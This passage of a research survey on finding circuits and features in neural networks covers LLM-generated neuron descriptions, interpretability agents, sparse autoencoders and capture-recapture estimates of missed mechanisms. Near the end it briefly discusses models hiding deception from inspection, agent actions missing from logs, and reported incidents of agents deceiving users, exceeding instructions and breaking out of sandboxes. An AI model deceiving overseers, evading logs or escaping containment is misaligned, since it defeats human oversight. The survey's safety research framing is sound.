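The proofs also treat each neuron as a separate part and require exactly the same output, while ACDC works with edges between larger components and allows a small change in output. Adolfi and colleagues say their results apply to searches for circuits of neurons inside transformers, and they list approximate outputs as future work. Allowing a range of values sometimes makes a hard problem easy. Linear programming, for example, takes polynomial time when variables can take fractional values, but becomes NP-complete if every variable has to be 0 or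 1.

Trained networks may also have a structure that makes the search easier. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a LessWrong post, makes a general version of this argument in reply to the claim that a network could hide deception undetectably. The post accepts that this is possible in principle but argues that training produces a special class of networks. It compares them to ordinary software. No method can verify every possible program, but engineers have verified versions of real operating systems. The author offers this argument as plausible but doesn't give it more than a 50% chance of being right.

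Some problems have structure that makes searching easier. Simas's digit classifier is a decision tree, so a program could check all 4.3 billion inputs by comparing the tree's branches instead of running each input. La Rosa and Gilpin's exact search ruled out nearly all of 15 billion formulas for real neurons. But neither example involves finding a circuit in a large network.

Adolfi and colleagues agree that networks could have structure that makes the search easier, but say that the evidence so far is against it. They add that researchers would still have to identify that structure to design algorithms with guarantees. Redundancy is one candidate. If a network performs a task in many ways, a search is more likely to find one of them. But the others are then competing explanations, so an easier search can miss more of the mechanism.

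### What solvers can and can't do

NP-complete problems are often solvable in practice. A program can translate any of them into a satisfiability problem, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and modern solvers handle many large satisfiability problems. Adolfi and colleagues raise the possibility of using such solvers for the local questions but don't test it. They also cite evidence that people often underestimate the limits of heuristics for hard problems.

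Hadad and colleagues used a solver to find the smallest hitting set for their blocking sets. This problem is NP-complete, but they note that solvers can often handle it efficiently. Their method as a whole was still slow.

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the AI alignment research group ARC, makes a more optimistic argument. If researchers had a formal definition of an explanation and a program to verify one, finding explanations would be a search problem with an easily computed objective, which ARC considers plausibly tractable. Local circuit questions meet this condition because running a circuit on an input verifies it for that input, but global questions require verifying a circuit on every input, which no known method can do quickly.

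For the same reason, a program can't efficiently translate the global question into a single satisfiability problem, assuming that $\Sigma_2^p$ is harder than NP. It could instead alternate between two solvers, as some program synthesizers do, with one proposing a small circuit and the other looking for an input where the circuit fails. Each step is the kind of problem that solvers often handle well, but in the worst case the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the network.

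## Language models that propose the explanations

The searches described so far go through sets of formulas, rules, programs or circuits whose size can be calculated. Researchers can instead show a language model some inputs that make a neuron fire and ask it to describe them in a sentence. These descriptions take little effort to produce and are easy to read. But the model proposes only a few, and nobody has a list of the ones it didn't propose.

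### From activations to a sentence

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. For each neuron, the method works as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 on a large collection of text and record how strongly the neuron fires on each token (a word or part of a word).
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts where the neuron fires most strongly, and ask for a short explanation.
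3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and some excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether neurons fired on all and only the inputs that fit their explanations. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role described.

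Most later work describes features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites one layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and each entry is a feature. Features tend to have clearer meanings than neurons, but a dictionary can contain millions of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the token-by-token prediction with cheaper tests. In the simplest test, detection, a model reads a feature's description and decides whether each excerpt should activate the feature. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, put the cost of describing 1.5 million features at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

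Testing a description can cost more than writing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports costs of $5 for writing descriptions of 540 features and $45 for scoring them. The expense of scoring discourages researchers from testing many candidates per feature.

### What the examples leave out

A model is unlikely to describe a pattern that is missing from its examples. Suppose 5% of a feature's activations come from a second, unrelated pattern. A random sample of 40 examples has a 13% chance of missing that pattern ($0.95^{40}$), and a random sample of ten has a 60% chance. If the second pattern activates the feature only weakly, the ten strongest examples will never include it.

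Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing 40 examples to base a description on. Descriptions based on the strongest activations were concise and good at ruling out inputs that don't activate the feature, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range of activations covered more, but some were too broad to be useful. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) traces most failures to descriptions that are too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds to dogs, or too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats.

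If the test also uses mostly strong activations, it won't expose a description that is too narrow. More recent designs try to catch descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. A second model then has to tell active excerpts from inactive ones, including some where a similar feature fires. A slightly too broad description would probably fail on those excerpts.

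The choice of text also affects which features can be explained. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 15% of each layer's features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so there were no examples to show the explaining model. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired.

Other features have no simple pattern in their inputs. One feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but its input-based description had a detection score of only 0.6, where guessing would give about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues describe such features by how the model's output changes when a feature is strengthened. On average, features with poor input-based scores did slightly better than other features when tested on these output effects.

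*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to describe a feature from its direction in the network's activations instead of from examples. But its filtering prompts favour features with one clear, local meaning, so the model may be poor at proposing other kinds of explanation.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose that each time the model writes a description, it has a probability $q$ of proposing the right one. The probability that $n$ independent samples all miss it is

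$$P(\text{miss})=(1-q)^n.$$

| Chance per sample ($q$) | Missed after 1 | After 25 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.4% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.01 | 99% | 78% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that samples its words at random could write almost any sentence, so with unlimited samples it would eventually write the right one. But $q$ can be so small that no feasible number of samples would help. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses greedy generation, where the model always picks the most likely next word. Repeating the same prompt would give the same description, so only changing the prompt or the examples could produce a different one.

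In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied how many descriptions they sampled for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To make the descriptions more diverse, they changed which 10 to 20 strong examples the model saw each time. For one neuron, five descriptions scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best said the neuron fires on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The others mentioned technical terms, particular capital letters, or stability and reliability. If one in five descriptions of this neuron is usually good, a single attempt would miss the good description 80% of the time, and 25 attempts would almost always find it.

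Across 2,000 neurons, the average best score rose quickly with the first few samples and then levelled off, following a power law. A curve fitted to the first 25 samples correctly predicted the results for up to 50.

Differences between neurons could explain why the gains slow down so much. If every neuron had $q=0.5$, 25 samples would miss about three descriptions in 100 million. If $q$ were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average miss rate would be

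$$\int_0^1(1-q)^n\,dq=\frac{1}{n+1},$$

which is still 4% after 25 samples and 2% after 50. This is also a power law. The easy neurons are soon finished, and the remaining misses come from neurons with a very small $q$. Choi and colleagues measured scores, not misses, so this is only a possible explanation.

The curve levels off below the best score that an English description can reach. Choi and colleagues trained the model that writes the descriptions, GPT-4o-mini, on its own best-scoring outputs. The original model would have needed 150 samples to match 50 from the retrained version, whose curve also levelled off at a higher score. Part of the gain may come from fitting the descriptions to the scoring model's preferences. Choi and colleagues had also trained the scoring model, and they warn that it may reward descriptions that people find less clear.

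The samples also need to differ from one another. Scores fell when Choi and colleagues added more worked examples to the prompt or asked the model to reason step by step first, and they suspect that both changes made the descriptions less varied. The final database used 25 samples for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones, at a total cost of about $0.046 per neuron.

### Agents that run experiments

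An agent is a language model that can use tools and decide what to do next. An interpretability agent can write new inputs, run the network on them and revise its hypothesis, instead of describing fixed examples.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly and has GPT-5 write four explanations. For each one, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature, and the program measures whether it does. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another test. One feature in the language model Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'" on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't".

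Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten features per layer, using four layers in each of three models. They measured how often new text written from a description activated the feature, and how well the description predicted activations on held-out text. SAGE did better on the first measure in all 12 layers, in one case by 0.67 to 0.12. Its gains on the second measure were smaller, and the two methods tied in one layer.

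The first measure favours narrow descriptions. If a feature fires on "can't" and also on French slang, text written from the description "can't" will activate it every time, even though the description omits the slang. SAGE's tests have the same weakness, because each text comes from an existing explanation. They can show that an explanation is too broad, but they are unlikely to reveal a second pattern that was missing from the first ten examples.

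In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) also test inputs that should not activate the feature. Their system, InterpAgent, starts with one description and revises it up to four times. For each version, it writes 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It then ranks all the versions on seven measures. The table shows how often the original description ranked first.

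| Model writing the descriptions | Features | Original ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 21% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 17% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently beats a single attempt. But if the original explanation and its four revisions were equally good, the original would come first only 20% of the time. It came first about that often with Gemini and Claude, so the benefit may come from having five candidates rather than from learning from the tests. With GPT-4o mini, the original did better than the average revision.

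InterpAgent made 13 model calls per feature and cost $0.006, about 30 times as much as one description. A fairer comparison would be with the best of about 30 separate descriptions, which would cost about the same in total.

InterpAgent can also look for features that respond to a given kind of prompt. In a small network trained on Python code, it found two of the four neurons that other researchers had linked by hand to closing quotation marks. It missed one because it was searching for neurons that distinguish single quotes from double quotes, and that neuron fires for both. The other works on a quantity that InterpAgent didn't measure.

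More experiments don't always lead to better explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains the parts of a known circuit. For each part, the agent considered three to five hypotheses per round and averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls. Across six published circuits, it did about as well as a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

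Both systems ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which could recite much of the circuit for the name task from memory, including the numbers of individual attention heads. When Haklay and colleagues heavily scrambled the experimental results, accuracy on that task fell sharply, so the systems weren't relying on memory alone. But a model is probably much more likely to propose a published explanation than an equally good unpublished one, so success on famous circuits may overstate how well agents would do on new ones.

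### Failing to propose and failing to recognise

When a method returns a poor description, the model may never have proposed a better one (an unreached miss), or the test may have ranked a better one too low (an outscored miss). These two kinds of miss need different remedies.

One way to separate failures in proposing explanations from failures in testing them is to add candidates from another source and see whether they score higher. In Hayes and colleagues' study of attention heads, a program borrowed from another head usually scored higher, so the failure was in proposing.

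Choi and colleagues made a similar comparison with a human expert, who saw the same kind of examples as the model and wrote about three descriptions for each of 100 neurons. The best of the model's 25 descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and the expert's best scored 0.55. But the expert did at least as well as the model on 25 of the 100 neurons, or 35 with a different scoring model. Some of these differences are probably noise, but they suggest that 25 samples still miss descriptions that a person can find in about three attempts.

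Different methods also miss different things. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for changes in agents' behaviour during training. One method had a language model summarise the agents' text, and another described features from a sparse autoencoder. The features picked up imperial role-play, ultimatums and self-correction, which the summaries largely missed. Only 21% of the hypotheses from summaries helped to tell early training from late, compared with 45% from single features and 90% from groups of related features. Yet experts rated the hypotheses from summaries highest for helpfulness and interpretability, so relying on human judgement alone would have favoured the least predictive source.

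Testing can also fail to confirm a good description. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, examined the proposal and testing of hypotheses separately, using circuits with known answers. With the stronger models, the first hypothesis usually fitted the observations. Failures more often came later, from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run or hypotheses that the agent never resolved. GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

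This makes testing look like the bigger problem, although a hypothesis can fit the observations and still be wrong. HyVE, the agent in this study, also accepts a hypothesis and moves on as soon as a test supports it. It can therefore miss a better one, like the search that returned "river" when "water" scored higher.

InterpAgent's results show how noisy the tests can be. Two of its descriptions of one feature were almost identical, and both mentioned informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. On the inputs written for the first description, the feature fired 2.5 standard deviations more strongly where it should than where it shouldn't. On the inputs written for the second, the difference was slightly negative. Since the descriptions mean nearly the same thing, the gap between the two results must come mostly from the test inputs. Testing every candidate on the same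 inputs would remove much of this noise.

Testing is still worthwhile when it separates clearly different ideas. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived two descriptions of one image neuron from the pictures that activated it strongly. In testing, "small round beards" had an activation rate of 0.26 and "curly dense coat" had 0.98.

### What free text gains and loses

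*Describe-and-Dissect* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes image neurons in free text, without labelled data or a fixed list of concepts. A method like this could describe Mu and Andreas's neuron as a detector of vertical rails, instead of "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

A failed search is much less informative when a language model proposes the explanations. When Network Dissection finds no match for a neuron, none of its 1,197 concepts fits. When La Rosa and Gilpin's exact search returns a formula with an IoU of 0.03, none of the other 15 billion formulas scores higher. If 100 sampled descriptions all fail, the sampling formula shows only that $q$ is probably below 3%, because a larger $q$ would have produced at least one success in at least 95% of such trials. That limit applies only to the model, prompt and method of choosing examples that were used, and it doesn't show whether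 a good description exists.

A sentence also has no fixed set of inputs that it covers, unlike a concept in Network Dissection, which covers the same labelled pixels no matter who runs the test. The sentence's score therefore depends on the model used to score it. Choi and colleagues' descriptions averaged 0.61 with the scoring model they had trained and 0.38 with a larger model they had only prompted.

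*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise, a structured language for describing features. Its descriptions were as accurate as those in ordinary English, and were shorter and more consistent. A fixed grammar might also make it possible to list and check some of the alternative descriptions, though it would exclude any that the grammar can't express.

### The limits of a feature dictionary

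Training a sparse autoencoder involves another search, before anyone writes a description. Training determines which features the dictionary contains, and a pattern without its own feature never gets a description.

In the version that Han and colleagues use, $x$ is the layer's original activations, $f$ lists how strongly each feature is active, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

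$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j,\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active at once.

A simplified case shows what this leaves out. Suppose a concept adds an amount $a$ to the activations, in a direction that nothing else uses. If a feature of unit length represents it with strength $f$, the loss from that direction is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f=a-\lambda/2$. When $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best strength is zero, so the dictionary ignores the concept. Otherwise, including it reduces the loss by $(a-\lambda/2)^2$ each time it appears. If it appears in a fraction $p$ of tokens, the average benefit is

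$$p\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

With $\lambda=2$, a concept of strength 2 that appears once in 1,000 tokens is worth 0.001. A concept of strength 10 that appears once in 10 million tokens is worth about 0.000008. If the dictionary has room for only one, training favours the common concept by more than 100 to 1, even though the network represents the rare one five times as strongly.

A larger dictionary can include features for rarer concepts. In Paulo and colleagues' sample of text, about 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 fired 200 times or fewer, compared with about 10% in a dictionary of 16,000. But more features require more descriptions to be written and tested, and the rarest features have the fewest examples to work from.

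The features also depend on how the dictionary was trained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries can behave alike without containing the same features. A concept missing from one dictionary may therefore appear in another, and researchers who describe only one can't tell which concepts it lacks only because of how it was trained.

Even perfect descriptions of the features would apply only to the reconstruction built from them. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) studies the common practice of keeping the $k$ strongest features and setting the rest to zero. The language model may behave differently when it runs on the resulting reconstruction, and anything the reconstruction leaves out has no feature to describe.

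Most dictionaries assign features to single tokens, and Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token excerpts to work poorly for features that depend on longer passages. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) instead learns features over 128-token passages and prompts a model to describe their topic, style or intent. The prompt says not to look for a trigger word, so the model would probably misdescribe a feature that does respond to a single word.

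## Estimating what a search has missed

A set of explanations doesn't show what it leaves out. Davies and Khakzar note that researchers who study only some neurons can't even put an upper limit on the probability that they have missed the important ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are. At least five methods can estimate what a search has missed, but none can detect every kind of miss.

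### Score bounds

One estimate compares the best score found with the highest score still possible. If a search finds a formula with an IoU of 0.036, and a calculation shows that no formula in the language can score above 0.050, a better search could gain at most 0.014. The exact search by La Rosa and Gilpin, which calculates such limits from counts of labelled locations, runs until this gap is zero. Someone with less time could stop it early and report the remaining gap. For circuits, the lower bound on size from Hadad and colleagues similarly limits how much smaller a circuit a better search could find.

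Exact search also shows how much of the error a better search can't fix. Among the ResNet neurons where beam search and exact search disagree, exact search raises the mean IoU by only 0.004, to 0.077, while a perfect match would score 1. The gains are similar in AlexNet (0.046 to 0.049) and DenseNet (0.039 to 0.041). The remaining shortfall must come from the concepts, the rules for combining them, the labels, the neuron's own noise or the strict firing threshold. The threshold alone can keep a correct explanation's IoU far below 1, as it did for the invented sky neuron.

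### Networks with known answers

Researchers can measure a search's recall directly if they already know what it should find. Tracr's compiled transformers provide certain answers, but they are unusual because most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained transformers to contain a chosen program. Their collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for the name task. The training works as follows:

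1. Assign each step of the program to an attention head or MLP in the new network.
2. Take two inputs. In both the program and the network, replace one step's value on the first input with its value on the second, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.
3. Make the same replacement in a component that has no assigned step, and penalise the network if its output changes.
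4. Penalise wrong answers on ordinary inputs too.

The third step is new. Gupta and colleagues found that without it, unassigned components also contributed to the computation, so the planted circuit was only part of the circuit responsible.

They compared five discovery methods on 16 of the models, scoring each by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random true edge above a random false one. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them, and plain EAP did poorly.

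A high AUROC doesn't guarantee high recall. Suppose a network has 20 true edges and 980 false ones, and a method ranks them with an AUROC of 0.95. The average true edge then has 49 false ones ranked above it, so a circuit made of the top 20 edges could miss every true edge.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) measured recall on GPT-2 small by treating the attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified for the name task as the known answer. The table also shows two faithfulness tests, one that uses patching and one that sets everything outside the circuit to zero.

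| Method | Patching | Zeros outside the circuit | Recall of known heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| EAP-GP, another variant | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The first three methods passed the patching test perfectly but missed at least a third of the known heads. Some of the missed heads may not matter. *MechRL* calls this kind of comparison "ground-truth recovery", but Gupta and colleagues object that circuits found by hand are not guaranteed to be the real ones. ACDC's recall may also reflect its settings, because its circuit didn't reproduce the behaviour either.

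### Do planted mechanisms resemble learned ones?

The methods rank differently on the two benchmarks. ACDC was among the best on InterpBench but the worst on GPT-2, while plain EAP did poorly on InterpBench but found 60% of the known heads in GPT-2. The comparisons differ in several ways, including whether they count edges or heads, but they give a reason to doubt that recall on planted circuits predicts recall on ordinary networks.

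Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that their networks resemble normally trained ones. In the example they show, the weights are spread out much like those of a normally trained network. They also ran ACDC on 11 tasks at many thresholds, disabled the components it rejected, and recorded the accuracy. The accuracy of their networks followed that of normally trained networks more closely than the accuracy of Tracr's networks did.

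But the training also makes the networks unusual. Their gradients are very small, which probably explains why plain EAP does badly on them. Each network performs only one task. The third training step also penalises any component outside the planted circuit that can change the output, so it discourages backup components like those in GPT-2 small. A search that finds everything in such a network could still miss the backups in an ordinary one. EAP's results suggest that a method can fail on InterpBench and still work on large models, contrary to Gupta and colleagues' description of the benchmark as a worst case.

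Researchers can also plant known features and check which ones a search recovers. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues generated artificial activations from 100 features, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a shared two-dimensional plane. Sparse autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane but divided it differently in each training run, so they didn't reliably recover the 20 individual features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that an autoencoder learns incorrect features if it is set to have the wrong number active at once.

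### Testing the score against a known answer

When the answer is known, researchers can also test the score without running a search. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* replaced some parts of ten InterpBench circuits and compared each altered circuit with the original. It measured how often KL divergence gave a better score to the circuit that matched the full network's answers less often on new inputs.

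Outscored misses occurred in 0% to 9.3% of pairs, depending on the model, when values from other inputs replaced everything outside the circuit. With zeros, they occurred in up to 77% of pairs. In one model, the rate was 72%, and the favoured circuits matched the network's answers an average of 61 percentage points less often.

The results for zeros need some caution because InterpBench's training lets unassigned components add the same constant to the output for every input. Setting those components to zero removes the constant and may damage even the correct circuit. Replacement values seem to be part of the problem more generally, since restoring some of the intact network's values reversed 96 of 100 selected errors.

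### Testing everything in a tiny network

In a very small network, a program can test every circuit and count how many fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two inputs. They ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 got every answer right.

They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its value is 0 when both are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if 1 and 2 both count as "on", and AND if only 2 does. Either reading is acceptable as long as the later neurons have readings consistent with it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 acceptable readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

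Méloux and colleagues also started from the other direction, with two algorithms for XOR, and looked for places in the network that could implement them. They used a stricter test, replacing an internal value in both the algorithm and the network with its value from another input, then checking that the outputs still agreed. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so intervening on the network didn't settle which algorithm it used.

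The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The medians for circuit readings are underestimates because the program skipped the largest circuits. No network had only one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

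Even if a tool searches perfectly and returns one of these explanations, its output doesn't show that thousands of others fit equally well. The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues didn't require the 85 circuits to be minimal, and some may be others with unnecessary parts added. But they report that selecting for simplicity or sparsity still left more than one explanation.

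Whether a search needs to find every explanation depends on how the explanation will be used. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control the network might accept any explanation that lets them do so. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about every circuit that could produce it, even after finding one that explains it perfectly.

### What the explanation leaves unexplained

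In large networks, researchers can check how much of the behaviour an explanation fails to reproduce. For a sparse autoencoder, the usual measure is explained variance. If $h$ is the layer's original activations, $\bar h$ their average and $\hat h$ the reconstruction, then

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

Gerasimov and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder on one layer of GPT-2, and these explained 83% to 90% of the variance. No feature describes the remaining 10% to 17%.

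A remainder shows that something is missing, but not what is missing or why. One way to find out is to add candidates and see whether the remainder shrinks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved its performance, so they carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed. This test can't detect anything that the larger autoencoder also missed.

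A small unexplained remainder is weak evidence that little is missing. In the CircuitKIT results, three circuits left nothing unexplained according to the patching test but lacked at least a third of the known heads. Rare mechanisms also have little effect on averages. If a mechanism completely changes the output on only one input in a million, leaving it out lowers average accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

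Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point, and called a feature unstable if it appeared in at most 5% of the other runs. Removing unstable features barely changed the explained variance, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. An autoencoder could therefore lack many unstable features and still score well on explained variance.

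The same remainder may also mean different things in different models. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* conjectures, without an experiment, that destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its output a lot, while GPT-4 might still predict most common words roughly right with only 5% of its circuits. If so, an explanation that reproduces 95% of a large model's typical behaviour could cover only a small part of what the model can do.

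### Comparing independent searches

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many of a second catch have marks. The same method, capture-recapture, could estimate how many mechanisms two searches have both missed.

Suppose one search finds 20 mechanisms, another finds 15, and 10 appear in both lists. The second search found half of the first search's mechanisms. If it finds half of all mechanisms, its 15 must be half of 30. In general, if the searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ mechanisms and share $m$, the estimated total is

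$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{20\times 15}{10}=30.$$

Together the searches found 25, so about five are missing. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 29.5, with a 95% interval of about 23 to 36, so between 0 and 11 could be missing.

The formula assumes that finding a mechanism with one search doesn't make the other more or less likely to find it. Suppose there are 60 mechanisms, but neither search can find 30 of them. The searches could still find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 30. That would suggest five were missed, when the true number is 35. Searches that favour different kinds of mechanism find fewer in common, which makes the estimate too high.

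Experience in software suggests that shared blind spots are the more common problem. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, the method entered software inspection in 1992 to estimate how many faults several inspectors had all missed. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, which leads to underestimates. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. Two interpretability searches would probably be too few as well.

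The accuracy of an estimate can depend heavily on which searches are combined. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log. The study combined two activity logs with a record of what had changed by the end of each run, and deliberately crashed the parts of the system that passed on the logs. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs, but in only 10 without the record of final changes. Because the same crashes had affected both activity logs, a different kind of evidence helped far more than a second log.

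The output gave no warning when the assumptions failed. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but was hardly any wider than before.

### Capture-recapture in interpretability

No published work appears to use capture-recapture to count missed mechanisms in neural networks. The closest data come from Gerasimov and colleagues, who recorded how often each feature reappeared across 96 autoencoders. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Two runs would therefore share about 12,300 features, and the capture-recapture formula gives a total of about 21,800. The two runs together would contain about 20,500 of these, so they would seem to have missed only about 1,300.

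The reappearance rates show that the two-run estimate is far too low. About 9.8% of the features in a run, or 1,600, were unstable. If each unstable feature has at most a 5% chance of appearing in any run, there must be at least $1{,}600/0.05=32{,}000$ of them for a single run to contain 1,600. The two-run estimate misses most of these features because it treats every feature as equally easy to find.

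But the 32,000 may not all be distinct. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space, as in their experiment with the planted plane. Each run may divide that region differently, in which case the number of features isn't the number of mechanisms. The problem may be greater in larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary were shared across runs.

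Any such estimate also depends on deciding when two searches have found the same thing. In the example with 20 and 15 mechanisms, two false matches would raise the overlap to 12 and lower the estimate of missed mechanisms from five to two. Two overlooked matches would raise that estimate to more than ten. Gerasimov and colleagues match features that point in similar directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the network's output.

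Similar estimators can use repeated samples from a language model that proposes explanations. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes several that use the number of items seen once or twice. Suppose a model writes 100 descriptions of a neuron containing 40 distinct ideas, and 12 of these ideas appear once and six appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next description contains a new idea is 12/100, or 12%. The Chao estimate of the number of ideas not yet seen is $12^2/(2\times6)=12$. Predictions of how many new ideas will appear are fairly reliable for up to another 100 descriptions, but can become unstable beyond that. These estimates apply only to the model, prompt and examples used to produce the samples.

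### Which misses each method can detect

| Method | Inexpressible | Unreached | Outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score bounds | No | Yes, if the missed explanation scores higher | No |
| Known answers | Yes, if the planted mechanism is outside the language | Yes | Yes, by scoring the planted answer |
| Testing everything | No | Yes | Shows ties, but needs other evidence to say which explanation is right |
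| Unexplained behaviour | Can show that something is missing, but not which kind of miss it is | Same | Same |
| Capture-recapture | Only if another search uses a language that can state it | Yes, if the searches have different blind spots | Only if another search uses a different score |

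## Do missed explanations create safety blind spots?

If a search labels a neuron for sinks as one for white sinks, the mistake harms nobody. The safety worry is that a search could miss a mechanism that makes a model do serious damage, and that the people responsible for the model would then believe it was safe. As an argument, this has five premises:

1. A model may contain a dangerous mechanism.
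2. Searches miss some of a model's mechanisms.
3. Searches miss dangerous mechanisms at least as often as harmless ones.
4. People treat a search that finds nothing as reassurance.
5. Other safety checks would not catch what the search missed.

There is strong evidence that searches miss mechanisms, but much less that being dangerous makes a mechanism harder to find. Asking a model well-chosen questions often reveals more than examining its internals.

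### Dangerous behaviour without a dangerous part

AI agents already do things their users never intended. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, charts real incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly exceeded its instructions. An agent can overreach by breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it.

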